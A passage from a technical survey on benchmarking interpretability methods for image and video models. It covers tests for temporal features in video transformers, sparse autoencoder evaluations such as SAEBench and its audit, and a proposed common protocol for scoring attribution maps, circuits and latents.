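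Ben-Ami and colleagues test the model more directly with the minimum required frame set. A frame selector ranks the frames, and the measure is the smallest number of top-ranked frames with which the model answers correctly. With one model and selector, the average for HERBench was 5.5 frames. The number changes with the model and the selector, and a lucky guess can lower it. To turn the oracle frames into ground truth for an attribution map, a benchmark would have to remove each one and record how the probability of the model's own answer changes, and do the same with comparable frames without marked evidence.

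### What to label

A video test set should have outlines of objects in every frame, including objects that leave the view and return. The outlines should cover the person performing the action and likely scene cues, such as the pool, the wicket and the backboard. Without outlines of the scene cues, a benchmark can show that a map missed the person but not what it marked instead.

Each event needs a labelled start and end time, as does each step in an instructional video. The cup clip, for instance, would have separate labels for the hand touching the cup, the cup sliding, and the cup falling. A test can then remove a whole event, which avoids the problem of redundant neighbouring frames. It should also separately remove an equally long stretch without an event, to measure the effect of the interruption itself.

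The organisers also have to host the videos. COIN is a list of YouTube addresses, and when Trędowicz and colleagues tried to download the videos, 7,587 of 10,526 were gone. Two groups that download such a dataset a year apart may test on different clips.

The last kind of label marks frames whose order matters. A clip of someone opening a box can look like someone closing it when played backwards, so the evidence includes the order in which the closed and open box appear. An attribution map can highlight both moments, but it scores each cell separately and cannot show which must come first. A benchmark can check whether the map highlights both moments, but should test order only with explanations that can represent it.

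## Whether a feature in a video model encodes motion

A feature inside a video model could encode which of two moments has to come first, which an attribution map can't show. One feature might be active while a lid rises and inactive while it falls, and another might be active whenever something moves left. Such features are temporal because computing their value requires more than one frame, while a static feature's value depends only on the current frame.

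Temporal and static features are hard to tell apart, because an object that moves also changes position. Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*, call this the coupling problem. Suppose a screen is six cells wide, with cell 1 at the left edge, and a ball enters from the right and speeds up:

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
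|---|---|---|---|
| Cell that contains the ball | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Cells moved left since the previous frame | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Temporal feature for leftward speed | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Static feature for closeness to the left edge | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The static feature has the value 3 in cells 1 and 2, 2 in cells 3 and 4, and 1 in cells 5 and 6. It contains no information about motion, yet its activations in this clip are identical to those of the speed feature.

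### Static and dynamic units

Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, measured whether the units of video networks respond more to appearance or to dynamics. They made two kinds of video pairs. In a dynamic pair, the same video appears in two visual styles, so colours and textures differ but the motion is the same. In a static pair, the two videos have the same style but their frames are in different orders.

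They averaged each unit's activation over each clip, then correlated the averages for paired clips across the dataset. A unit counts as dynamic if its correlation is above 0.5 on only the dynamic pairs, static if it is above 0.5 on only the static pairs, and joint if it is above 0.5 on both. Most networks encoded more static than dynamic information. The main exception among action classifiers was a network with a separate branch that samples frames at a higher rate.

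For whole layers, they turned the average correlations $S$ into shares of units:

$$\text{share}_{\text{dynamic}} = \frac{e^{S_{\text{dynamic}}}}{e^{S_{\text{static}}} + e^{S_{\text{dynamic}}} + e^{1}}$$

The last term stands for pairs of identical clips, which have a correlation of 1. The formula never gives a share near zero, so even a layer with $S_{\text{static}} = 1$ and $S_{\text{dynamic}} = 0$ gets a dynamic share of 16%. One network had shares of 21% dynamic and 38% static, which correspond to correlations of about 0.37 and 0.95. A benchmark should report the correlations because the shares understate how far the network leaned towards static information.

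The pairs also don't solve the coupling problem. Changing the style leaves the ball where it was, and shuffling the frames doesn't change a position feature's average over the clip. The feature for closeness to the left edge could therefore score high on both kinds of pairs and count as joint, as if it encoded some dynamics.

The study is still useful for choosing data. When Kowal and colleagues trained networks on shuffled frames, accuracy fell much more on Something-Something v2 than on Diving48, a dataset of dives that its creators designed to require motion. Shuffling frames is a simple way to check whether a dataset requires motion before using it to test explanations of motion.

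### Concept discovery and motion probes

Classifying features as static or dynamic can't identify a more specific concept, such as an object falling into a container. *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (Kowal, Dave and colleagues, 2024) introduces VTCD, a method that finds concepts without a fixed list. It divides each video's activations into connected regions that extend through space and time, then groups similar regions from different videos. To measure a concept's importance, VTCD masks random sets of concepts over thousands of runs and averages the loss in performance. Masking one concept at a time had little effect, because a transformer's attention heads are partly redundant.

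In VideoMAE, the most important concept for "dropping something into something" highlighted the object until its release, then both the object and the container. In a model trained to track hidden objects, concepts could be checked against known outlines. The best-matching concepts had an average IoU of 74% with containers and 70% with objects that hide others, but only 19% with the tracked object. The model's own output reached 78%, 77% and 37%, respectively.

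These scores show that some concepts follow objects, which a model can do by recognising the object's appearance in every frame. A concept that highlights a falling cup might respond to any cup in mid-air. VTCD is good for finding candidate temporal features, but confirming them takes another test.

Probes are more specific because they target a chosen motion property. According to Li and colleagues, *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph and colleagues, 2026) used rendered balls with controlled velocity and acceleration. It found that a linear probe could read the direction of motion from some layers of V-JEPA 2 and of a later version of VideoMAE.

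However, a linear probe on the whole clip can compute motion that no single feature encodes. If the activations contain the ball's position in frame 1 and its position in frame 3, the probe can subtract the first from the second. For the clip in the table, it gets 1 − 6 = −5, a movement of five cells to the left. The probe's success shows that the activations contain the information needed to compute motion, but the model itself may not do the subtraction.

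### The no-false-positives test

Li and colleagues designed a test that static features should fail. They render a white ball on a plain grey background, so position is the only thing that changes between frames. For each frame, they record a feature's activation at the patch that contains the ball's centre. The clips have to meet these conditions:

- The starting position is random, with every point in a wide area equally likely.
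- The ball's motion is independent of its starting position.
- The starting area is large enough that the ball could be anywhere on the screen in every frame, whatever its motion.
- The activation counts as zero when the ball's centre is off-screen.

The third condition means that the ball starts off-screen in some clips and never appears in others. All of these clips stay in the test.

Let $\psi_t$ be the feature's activation in frame $t$ and $\tau_t$ a motion property, such as speed. The covariance within one clip of $T$ frames is

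$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\psi_t - \bar\psi)(\tau_t - \bar\tau)$$

where the bars denote averages over the clip. For a static feature, the average of $C$ over all starting positions is zero. The proof has four steps:

1. The differences $\tau_t - \bar\tau$ add up to zero, so $\bar\psi$ drops out and $C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \psi_t(\tau_t - \bar\tau)$.
2. Keep the motion fixed and average over starting positions. The values of $\tau_t$ stay the same, so only the average activation in each frame matters.
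3. A static feature depends only on where the ball is. Every position on the screen is equally likely in every frame, so the average activation is the same number $\mu$ in each frame.
4. The average covariance is therefore $\frac{\mu}{T}\sum_t(\tau_t - \bar\tau) = 0$.

If the average covariance clearly differs from zero, the feature can't be static.

The six-cell screen illustrates this with the same speeds, 1, 2 and 3, and eleven clips. The ball's position in frame 1 ranges from cell 1 to cell 11 across the clips, and cells 7 to 11 are off-screen. In frame 1, the ball is in each visible cell in exactly one clip, so the static feature's activations add up to 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 12. They also add up to 12 in frame 3. The speeds differ from their average by −1, 0 and 1, so the static feature's covariances total (12 − 12)/3 = 0. The speed feature's activations add up to 6 in frame 1 and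 18 in frame 3, so its covariances total (18 − 6)/3 = 4, or 0.36 per clip.

Of these clips, only the one in the table shows the ball in all three frames. An experimenter who discarded the others would measure a covariance of 0.67 for both features and mistake the static feature for a speed feature.

The guarantee also requires covariance and fails for correlation. Li and colleagues give the example of a static feature whose covariances in three equally likely cases are 1, −½ and −½, which average zero. Correlation doesn't depend on the size of the response, so the same cases give correlations of 1, −1 and −1, which average −⅓.

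### What the test found

Li and colleagues tested each feature against speed, direction, horizontal velocity, vertical velocity and size of acceleration, using 3,000 clips of 16 frames made with the Kubric video generator. They chose a mix of motions from a pool of 4,000 so that these five properties were almost uncorrelated within clips. For models whose patches span two frames, they averaged each property over both frames.

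They tested the last layer of VideoMAE, V-JEPA 2 and TimeSformer, a video transformer that applies attention separately over space and time. DINOv2 was the negative control. It processes each frame by itself, so it can't have temporal features. The table shows how many features the test flagged, both for the coordinates of the activation vector and for SAE latents:

| Model | Coordinates flagged | Latents flagged | Latents with enough response to test |
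|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE, fine-tuned on actions | 707 of 768 (92%) | 109 of 6,144 | 637 |
| VideoMAE | 540 of 768 (70%) | 172 of 6,144 | 571 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 294 of 1,024 (29%) | 62 of 8,192 | 2,783 |
| TimeSformer | 426 of 768 (55%) | 13 of 6,144 | 93 |
| DINOv2 | 0 of 768 | 0 of 6,144 | 597 |

Most latents never respond to a white ball, because the SAEs were trained on videos of hands and objects. Of the latents that respond enough to test, the share flagged ranges from 2% for V-JEPA 2 to 30% for VideoMAE without fine-tuning. In V-JEPA 2, the test flagged 84% of the coordinates at a middle layer but 29% at the last one, so a comparison of models has to fix the layer or report several.

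The result for DINOv2 is good evidence that position alone doesn't trigger the test. With a finite number of clips, chance can still produce a false flag. The significance threshold corrects for the number of features but not for testing five motion properties, so a fully static model could average up to 0.25 false flags.

A more serious gap is that the proof covers only features that ignore the frame number, while video transformers receive information about where each patch lies in time. If balls tend to move faster late in the clips, a feature for "late frame" will covary with speed even though it doesn't encode motion. DINOv2 receives no frame numbers, so testing it can't reveal this problem. A benchmark could add clips of a stationary ball and compare the feature activations on them with the speeds from other clips. Any feature that the test still flags depends on the frame number.

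### Activations with planted motion

Nobody knows which features of VideoMAE encode motion, so Li and colleagues also built artificial activation vectors of 768 numbers. Five directions carried the motion properties, 100 carried information that stayed constant within a clip, 50 carried position, and the rest was a little noise.

They first tested directions with a known share of motion. The test flagged none of the 200 directions without motion, 17 of 20 when motion made up 0.0025% of the direction's squared length, and all 20 when it made up 0.004% or more.

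This sensitivity affects how to interpret the 92% for fine-tuned VideoMAE, because a coordinate that encodes almost only appearance can still be flagged for a trace of motion. Real activations may be noisier, but the count of flagged coordinates doesn't measure how much of a model is devoted to motion.

They then trained an SAE on the artificial vectors. The test flagged 8 of its 6,144 latents, with no false positives. On average, the flagged latents had 58% of their squared length in the five motion directions, 198 times the share for unflagged latents. This supports using the test on SAEs, at least when motion occupies a few separate directions. When the planted directions overlapped, the test flagged more latents, again without false positives.

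### Which motion concept a feature encodes

Most of the flagged coordinates covaried with the size of acceleration, including 254 of the 294 in V-JEPA 2. But a feature for one motion property can covary with another, so the test doesn't show that video models mainly encode acceleration.

Li and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a second set of clips in which speed and acceleration had a correlation of 0.88. In fine-tuned VideoMAE, the test flagged 59 latents for acceleration and flagged 45 of those for speed as well. Someone who didn't know how the clips were made might conclude that the model encodes speed and acceleration together.

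Choosing motions in which the five properties are uncorrelated reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since a model may encode properties that nobody listed. Li and colleagues prove that no mix of motions can make velocity uncorrelated with every other temporal concept, even after excluding concepts that merely restate velocity. The question of which direction encodes velocity may not have a single answer either. If a model's activations contain velocity along $d_v$ and acceleration along $d_a$, then for any number $\alpha$

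$$\text{vel}\,d_v + \text{acc}\,d_a = \text{vel}\,(d_v + \alpha d_a) + (\text{acc} - \alpha\,\text{vel})\,d_a$$

Both sides describe the same activations, but the direction for velocity is $d_v$ on the left and $d_v + \alpha d_a$ on the right. A benchmark can therefore use this test to check the label "temporal", but not to decide between "speed" and "acceleration".

### Temporal features that the test misses

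If a ball moves left throughout a clip, a feature for "moving left" has the same activation in every frame. Its covariance with velocity is then zero, so detecting it requires clips in which the ball changes speed and direction.

Whether the test finds a feature also depends on how the property is expressed as a number. Direction is an angle from −180° to 180°, and leftward motion is where the angle jumps from one end to the other. A feature for moving left is equally active on both sides of the jump, so its covariance with the angle can be close to zero. This may help explain why the test flagged no coordinates for direction in the last layer of V-JEPA 2. Horizontal velocity is better for finding such a feature.

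The test also can't detect motion features that a ball doesn't activate, such as one for a hand turning over. Detecting features for increasing brightness would require clips in which brightness changes. A missing flag therefore isn't evidence that a feature is static, and a benchmark shouldn't penalize a method for labeling an unflagged feature "temporal".

### Whether the features affect the output

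Li and colleagues tested whether the flagged latents matter by removing their directions from the activations and measuring accuracy on Something-Something v2. For comparison, they removed the same number of latents that had shown little sign of motion, and the same number of randomly chosen unflagged latents.

| Model | Nothing removed | Temporal latents | Latents with little sign of motion | Random latents |
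|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE, fine-tuned | 62.9% | 57.2% | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 68.1% | 57.8% | 54.0% | 56.2% |
| TimeSformer | 49.5% | 46.0% | 45.5% | 49.0% |

Removing temporal latents did the most damage in VideoMAE but the least in V-JEPA 2. A narrower test used 35 pairs of classes that differ in the direction, speed or outcome of a movement, such as pushing something left or right. Removing the temporal latents lowered accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, and removing random latents had a similar effect in V-JEPA 2.

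Altering a single latent could change a model's prediction. One latent in VideoMAE switched the prediction for 67% of videos between "spinning continues" and "spinning quickly stops". But the researchers set the latents to values far larger than normal, and some latents that showed little sign of encoding motion also switched predictions.

Li and colleagues suggest that the classifier on top of the model combines static features from different frames, as a linear probe can. In that case, the model could recognise leftward motion without using a feature for it. The test with the white ball may also have missed the temporal latents that matter for videos of hands. The results don't distinguish these explanations, but they show that a benchmark needs separate scores for whether a feature is temporal and whether the model uses it.

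### SAE latents that flicker

On video, SAE latents can also switch on and off while the object they represent stays in view, because SAEs usually process each patch of each frame separately. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Dokme and Vishwanath, 2026) measured the correlation between a feature's activation in one frame and in the next. On Something-Something v2, it was 0.435 for DINOv2's original activations but 0.277 for the latents of a TopK SAE. A TopK SAE keeps only the most active latents, so a small change in the picture can push one out. A latent for a hand might be active in frame 3, inactive in frame 4 and active again in frame 6, although the hand stayed in view. For this reason, Li and colleagues used SAEs without a TopK rule.

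Dokme and Vishwanath added a training objective that rewards similar latents for the same patch in neighbouring frames. With a nested dictionary, the correlation between latents in neighbouring frames rose to 0.462, but the share of variance that the SAE reconstructed fell from 45% to 28%. The new latents also change more smoothly than the activations they are supposed to describe. A higher correlation isn't necessarily more faithful, since some latents, such as one for a collision, should be active only briefly. A benchmark should therefore use the correlation in the original model's activations as the target.

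Smoothness also isn't evidence that a feature encodes motion. DINOv2's original activations had a correlation of 0.435, even though the model processes every frame separately.

### Monosemanticity scores across models

Dokme and Vishwanath also compared SAEs for VideoMAE and DINOv2 using MS, the score for how similar the inputs that activate a latent are. They first measured similarity with each model's own activations, then with CLIP's:

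| SAE trained on | MS in the model's own space | MS in CLIP's space |
|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE | about 0.97 | about 0.68 |
| DINOv2 | about 0.36 | about 0.68 |

VideoMAE's latents seem far clearer than the other model's when similarity is measured in each model's own space, but the difference disappears when CLIP's space is used for both. It therefore probably comes from how the two models' spaces measure similarity. VideoMAE may give most clips similar activations, which would raise the chance level.

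Dokme and Vishwanath conclude that the two models' latents are equally monosemantic, but a score of 0.68 could also be close to chance. Filus and Pokuciński found an average similarity of 0.52 between pictures in CLIP's space, and clips of hands moving objects may be more alike than that. All 12 SAEs in the comparison scored between 0.668 and 0.683 with CLIP, so the score barely distinguished them. The average similarity of random clips would show whether these scores are above chance.

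CLIP also captures motion poorly. It was trained on still images, so its embeddings of a cup moving left and a cup moving right are similar. A latent for leftward motion, which responds to cups, cars and hands, could therefore score lower than a latent for cups. A comparison of video models should use the same outside encoder for every model, subtract the score of random clips, and repeat the calculation with an encoder that is sensitive to motion.

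### Order, causation and interaction

The clips of a single ball cover only simple motion. Li and colleagues show that their proof extends to two balls if the starting positions are independent of each other and of both motions. A feature for "the balls are close together" then has zero average covariance with the first ball's speed. Collisions break these conditions, because whether a ball changes course depends on where the other is. Tests of causation and interaction therefore need a different design.

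To test whether a feature encodes the order of frames, the organisers could render an action and play it backwards. Clips of a box opening and closing would then contain the same frames, so a static feature would have the same average activation in both. Starting the action at different times would help distinguish features that respond to order from those that respond to frame number.

A test for causation could use videos of one ball rolling into another. In one version the second ball moves off at once, and in the other it waits for half a second after contact. Both versions show the same positions, but the delayed one repeats the frame of contact. If a feature responds to the first version but not the second, it depends on timing, which is part of what makes the collision look like a cause. This result would rule out a feature that only detects two balls touching, but it wouldn't prove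 that the feature encodes causation.

The TCOW Kubric dataset, which Kowal and colleagues used to test VTCD on hidden objects, could help with interaction. It has 4,000 rendered videos with random object positions and motions, and includes objects that disappear behind or inside others. The clips aren't paired, but the same generator could produce matched pairs. For example, one clip could show a cup coming down over a ball, and the other could show the same cup coming down over an empty spot. Once the cup is down, the frames are identical, so any difference in a feature's activation has to come from earlier frames.

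## A common protocol for comparing methods

Deletion curves, edited pairs, planted faults and clicking tasks each test something different. A benchmark that includes them all needs rules for choosing among the tests and for combining their results.

### How much the scores disagree

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduces LATEC, a large comparison of attribution methods. It applies 17 methods to flat images, 3D medical scans and point clouds (sets of points that outline an object in space), with three datasets and three architectures for each input type. Of the 20 metrics that score the resulting attribution maps, 11 measure faithfulness, six measure robustness (whether the map stays similar when the input changes slightly) and three measure complexity (whether the map concentrates on a few pixels). Some methods work only on some networks or inputs,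 which leaves 7,560 combinations.

The faithfulness metrics can rank the same method at opposite ends of the list. LRP Attention combines a transformer's attention weights with layer-wise relevance propagation. On images, three of the 11 metrics, including ROAD, rank it first of 17, and three others rank it 16th or last. Its average rank of 7.5 alone would make it look like a middling method.

Klein and colleagues tested how often the metrics agree on a method's rank more closely than random rankings would. The metrics did so in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP (a sampling version of SHAP) and Expected Gradients (Integrated Gradients averaged over many starting images), but in only about 27% of cases for Occlusion and a few others. Part of this difference probably arises because a clearly bad method ranks near the bottom on most metrics, while a small change in score can move a method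 in the middle of the list by several places. Nine of the 11 faithfulness metrics, for example, rank Kernel SHAP 13th or lower on images.

LATEC ranks the methods separately on each metric, then reports each method's average rank and its spread. Reporting the spread is a good idea, but the average gives every metric equal weight, as if all were independent. At least six of the 11 faithfulness metrics remove or restore parts of the input in the order given by the map. If they all give compact maps better scores, as the random rectangles suggested for ROAR, they can outweigh the rest. A benchmark should group such metrics and count the group once.

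Expected Gradients was among the best methods for faithfulness and robustness, but last on all three complexity metrics for images. Klein and colleagues distrust those metrics because they treat every pixel separately, so a map with a few scattered pixels counts as simpler than one with a single compact patch. LATEC also found no substantial gain in faithfulness from SmoothGrad or VarGrad, although VarGrad was one of the two best methods in ROAR.

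The rankings mostly held across datasets and architectures within one kind of input, though Grad-CAM and its relatives were again an exception. This is more encouraging than the results from synthetic scenes. But the rankings changed considerably between kinds of input. LIME and Kernel SHAP, for example, were much more faithful on point clouds than on images. There is therefore little reason to expect a ranking from photographs to hold for video, which LATEC does not cover.

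### Testing the metrics

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) evaluates the metrics instead of the methods they score. Its framework, MetaQuantus, changes either the picture or the network's weights. A metric's scores should hardly move after a small change that leaves the predicted class the same, and should get worse after a disruptive change that alters it.

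MetaQuantus measures four things and averages them into a number from 0 to 1:

- After small changes, it compares the old and new scores with a significance test and records the p-value, which should be high.
- After small changes, it also records how often each attribution method keeps its rank.
- After disruptive changes, it records one minus the p-value.
- After disruptive changes, it also records how often the score gets worse.

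None of the ten metrics scored close to 1 on ImageNet. Pixel Flipping, a deletion test, scored 0.70; the Pointing Game scored 0.54; and Faithfulness Correlation, which removes random sets of pixels, scored 0.48.

These numbers are hard to interpret without a chance level and a realistic maximum. If a good metric's scores change only by random noise, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5, so the realistic maximum is $(0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.875$. A metric that output random numbers would get 0.5 on three of the parts and a third on the ImageNet test, which ranks three methods, each of which would keep its place a third of the time. Its average would be 0.46. Faithfulness Correlation was therefore hardly better than random numbers in this set-up, while Pixel Flipping was a little over halfway from chance to the maximum.

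The first part also favours coarse metrics. The Pointing Game gives each map only 0 or 1, so a little noise rarely changes the score. It got 0.87 on this part when the noise was in the weights. But its coarseness is a disadvantage after disruptive changes, because a map that already misses the object can't get a worse score.

Hedström and colleagues point out that tests like these can show only whether a metric is reliable. A reliable metric can still measure the wrong thing. Checking for this requires at least some cases with a known answer, where the metric should rank a correct explanation first.

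### SAEBench and its audit

Research on language models has gone further towards shared benchmarks. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 SAEs of seven types on the same layers of two language models, with three dictionary sizes and many levels of sparsity. They scored the SAEs on eight metrics. One script runs the whole suite, which they designed to take no more than one to two hours per SAE.

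Developers had mostly judged an SAE by how accurately it reconstructs activations with a given number of active latents. SAEBench showed that this measure poorly predicts scores on the other metrics. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly less accurately than the best SAE types but had the best scores on five of the eight metrics at the usual levels of sparsity. On the smaller language model, they lost this advantage on one of the metrics, perhaps because that model represents the tested concepts less well. Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing SAEs at several levels of sparsity, since many scores depend on it. They advise against combining the metrics into a single score, because any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

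Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the suite a year later, having helped to write it. Two of the five metrics that favoured Matryoshka SAEs failed the audit:

- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) trains a classifier for each of several classes, such as professions. It switches off the latents that matter most to one classifier and checks that only this classifier gets worse.
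- Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on a misleading attribute, such as gender when the task is to identify a profession. It switches off the latents for gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

SCR could easily be adapted to Waterbirds by replacing profession and gender with bird and background, so its failure matters for vision. Chanin generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features and trained 35 SAEs on them. Eleven of these scored higher on SCR than a perfect control SAE, whose latents exactly matched the 4,096 most common features. When the test switched off 500 latents instead of ten, SAEs that recovered the true features better tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.64. On a real language model, both SCR and TPP scores fell during SAE training when the test switched off 500 latents, as if training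 made the SAEs worse.

Chanin also ran each metric five times on one unchanged SAE. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, two single-run scores have to differ by about

$$|\Delta| = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is significant at the 95% level.

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
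| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself.

Retraining the SAE from a different random start adds more variation. Chanin trained four variants of Matryoshka SAE from three starts each. Only seven of 34 metrics could distinguish the variants with confidence, and four of those measure reconstruction. On several of the other metrics, each start produced a different winner, so a developer who trained each variant once would have picked a winner more or less at random.

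Sparse probing with 113 datasets was the most reliable metric. Its classifiers are also trained more carefully than those in the older version, so the number of datasets may not be the only reason for its reliability. Still, Choi and colleagues used six datasets for sparse probing of vision models, which may be too few to tell similar SAEs apart.

### MIB and its private test sets

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) has two tracks for language models. One is for finding circuits, and the other is for locating where the activations encode a particular variable, such as which answer option is correct. MIB uses the same tasks and models for every method, and the same counterfactual for each input. A counterfactual is a second input that usually calls for a different answer.

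To test a circuit, the organisers replace all activations outside it with those from the counterfactual. Mueller and colleagues stress that the choice of counterfactual largely defines the task. This applies to images too, because a copy of the image without the zebra and a copy with a different background would lead to different circuits.

MIB defines a circuit's faithfulness as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

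where $m$ is how strongly the model prefers the original input's answer to the counterfactual's. $N$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. A circuit with the same preference as the full model has $f = 1$.

A method could look good at one convenient circuit size, so MIB measures $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. The CPR score is the area under the resulting curve. The CMD score is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. CMD penalises circuits that outperform the full model, which the usual definition of faithfulness does not.

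*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a public competition on MIB. Different teams did best on the two scores, CPR and CMD. One baseline method had a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 for the same model and task. These scores must describe different sets of circuits, because if the area under the curve (CPR) is 3.20, the area between the curve and 1 (CMD) must be at least 2.2. A vision benchmark should compute both scores from the same submission, since a user needs one circuit, not a separate one for each score.

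MIB also includes a network with a known circuit. On that network, a simple method that replaces activations with their average recovered the true connections slightly better than a more elaborate method (0.78 against 0.71). On GPT-2, the simple method's CMD was nearly ten times worse. This may be because CMD replaces activations with counterfactual ones, as the elaborate method does. A benchmark that used only one kind of replacement would favour methods that use the same kind.

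In the second track, a supervised method did best, and SAE latents did no better than the model's neurons. Mueller and colleagues see such clear differences between methods as a sign of real progress in the field.

Entrants to the competition uploaded circuits, and the organisers scored them on private test sets. In one task, the model must identify which of two people received an object. The private set for this task uses names and objects that never appear in the public data, so a circuit tuned to particular names would do badly. Another private set has only 50 questions, which limits the precision of comparisons between methods.

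Only three teams entered the circuit track, and one entered the other track. One team's main methods covered only three of the 11 combinations of model and task. Averaging each team's submitted scores would compare results on different tests, so a vision benchmark needs a small core set of tests that every entrant must run.

### Shared software for images and video

Hedström and colleagues ran their tests with Quantus, their software library of metrics for attribution maps, which covers faithfulness, robustness, localisation, randomisation, complexity and mathematical axioms. Klein and colleagues also built on Quantus. Shared code prevents accidental differences between studies, but users still choose the filler, the patch size and the similarity measure, and all of these can change a ranking. A benchmark therefore has to publish its settings along with its code.

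*Prisma* (2025) describes a toolkit for studying a model's internal parts, a much larger version of the one in Joseph's post. The toolkit supports more than 75 model configurations, including CLIP, DINO and the video models ViViT and V-JEPA. It records activations from all of them in the same way and can train SAEs on those activations.

None of the benchmarks described so far scores methods on both images and video. Prisma supports both kinds of model, but it supplies tools rather than a fixed set of tests. A common benchmark could give video models each photograph as a series of identical frames, as V-JEPA 2's training did. The same edited pairs would then work for image and video models. Motionless clips are unusual inputs for a model such as VideoMAE, though, so organisers should first check that it still recognises the objects in them.

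### A proposed protocol

The protocol below synthesizes the evidence so far and is not an existing standard. Each type of output has its own track because no single test suits them all.

| Track | What entrants submit | Main tests | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps for images | Code that returns a map | Swapping the object or the background; removing regions singly and together | Random map, central blob, random rectangle, untrained network |
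| Attribution maps for video | Code that returns a map over space and time | Removing labelled events | The same, plus a random block of frames and evenly spaced frames |
| Labels for units and latents | A short description of each | Predicting activations across the whole range, including on edited pairs | Labels from other units |
| SAEs | Trained weights | Matching labels; responding to the right edits and ignoring others | Untrained SAE, latent that never activates |
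| Circuits | One ranked list of connections | Reproducing the model's output on each picture; recovering known circuits | Empty circuit, random circuits of the same size |
| Concept bottleneck models | The trained model | Responding to edited attributes; accuracy from the concept scores alone | A model that infers every concept from the class |
| Temporal features | A list of features | Moving balls, reversed clips | Features from DINOv2 |

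All tracks could also share an optional task of predicting how a given edit will change the model's output. Only this task would allow a direct comparison between a heatmap and a circuit.

The rules would be as follows:

1. The organisers publish the exact weights, image preparation and frame sampling for each network. A reasonable first set is a ResNet-50, a supervised vision transformer, CLIP, DINOv2, VideoMAE and V-JEPA 2, plus several networks with planted faults of different strengths.
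2. A task counts only for networks that perform it reliably. The MIB competition required 75% accuracy.
3. Every metric has to rank a known correct explanation above both imperfect explanations and the controls before it enters the benchmark. SCR would fail, because it ranked the perfect SAE below some of the trained ones.
4. Entrants train SAEs and other learned methods from at least five random starts. The organisers publish the smallest reliable difference for each metric and treat smaller gaps as ties.
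5. Entrants choose a limit on how many times their method may run the network for each picture, such as 1, 20 or 1,000, and compete only with others under the same limit.
6. Results appear by track, network and test before anyone averages them. If a method can't do a test, its entry stays blank and doesn't count as zero.

The limit on runs matters because a method with enough runs can simply measure the answer, as in the single-patch removal test.

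Some labels can be public so that developers can test their ideas, while others stay hidden for the official scores. Hiding labels works for human annotations, but not when the answer comes from running the network, because anyone with the pictures and the public weights can make the swaps and see the result. For those tests, the pictures have to stay hidden, so entrants submit code and the organisers run it.

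### Putting scores on one scale

A score of 0.70 may be excellent on one test and close to chance on another. The correction used for the SAE collages and the forced-choice studies applies to any test with a known chance level and ceiling:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{chance}}$$

Chance scores 0 and the ceiling scores 1. The formula also works when lower raw scores are better. If a random map has a deletion score of 0.40 and the best achievable score is 0.10, a map with 0.25 gets $(0.25 - 0.40)/(0.10 - 0.40) = 0.5$.

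This hypothetical example compares two methods on two tests. In the first test, a map has to show whether the bird or the background affected the output more. The second test measures the share of the map that falls on the event that mattered in a video.

| Test | Chance | Ceiling | Method A | Method B | A, normalised | B, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird or background | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
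| Event in a video | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

A is better on photographs and B is better on video. The overall winner depends on how the organisers average the tests:

| Average | Method A | Method B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, equal weights | 0.600 | 0.615 | B |
| Normalised, equal weights | 0.550 | 0.525 | A |
| Normalised, video counts double | 0.467 | 0.533 | B |
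| Normalised, equal weights, first ceiling raised to 1.00 | 0.470 | 0.475 | B |

Method A wins on normalised scores whenever the photograph test has more than about 45% of the weight. In the last row, raising the ceiling from 0.90 to 1.00 changes the winner even though neither method's output has changed. This is more worrying, because a ceiling is often an estimate. Normalising makes scores easier to read, but it also gives more weight per raw point to tests with a small gap between chance and ceiling. If a test's gap is only a few times larger than the noise, the organisers should leave that test out of any average.

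Averaging ranks, as LATEC does, avoids the need for a ceiling, but adding a method can change how the others compare. Suppose method A ranks first on photographs and B ranks first on video. With only these two methods, they tie at an average rank of 1.5. If a third method, C, ranks between them on photographs and last on video, A still averages 1.5, but B now averages 2 and falls behind A.

An average score can still help someone whose needs match its weights. A hospital that uses only still images could give video zero weight. The benchmark's website could let readers set the weights and show how much the weights can change before a different method ranks first.

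### Accurate descriptions or practical success

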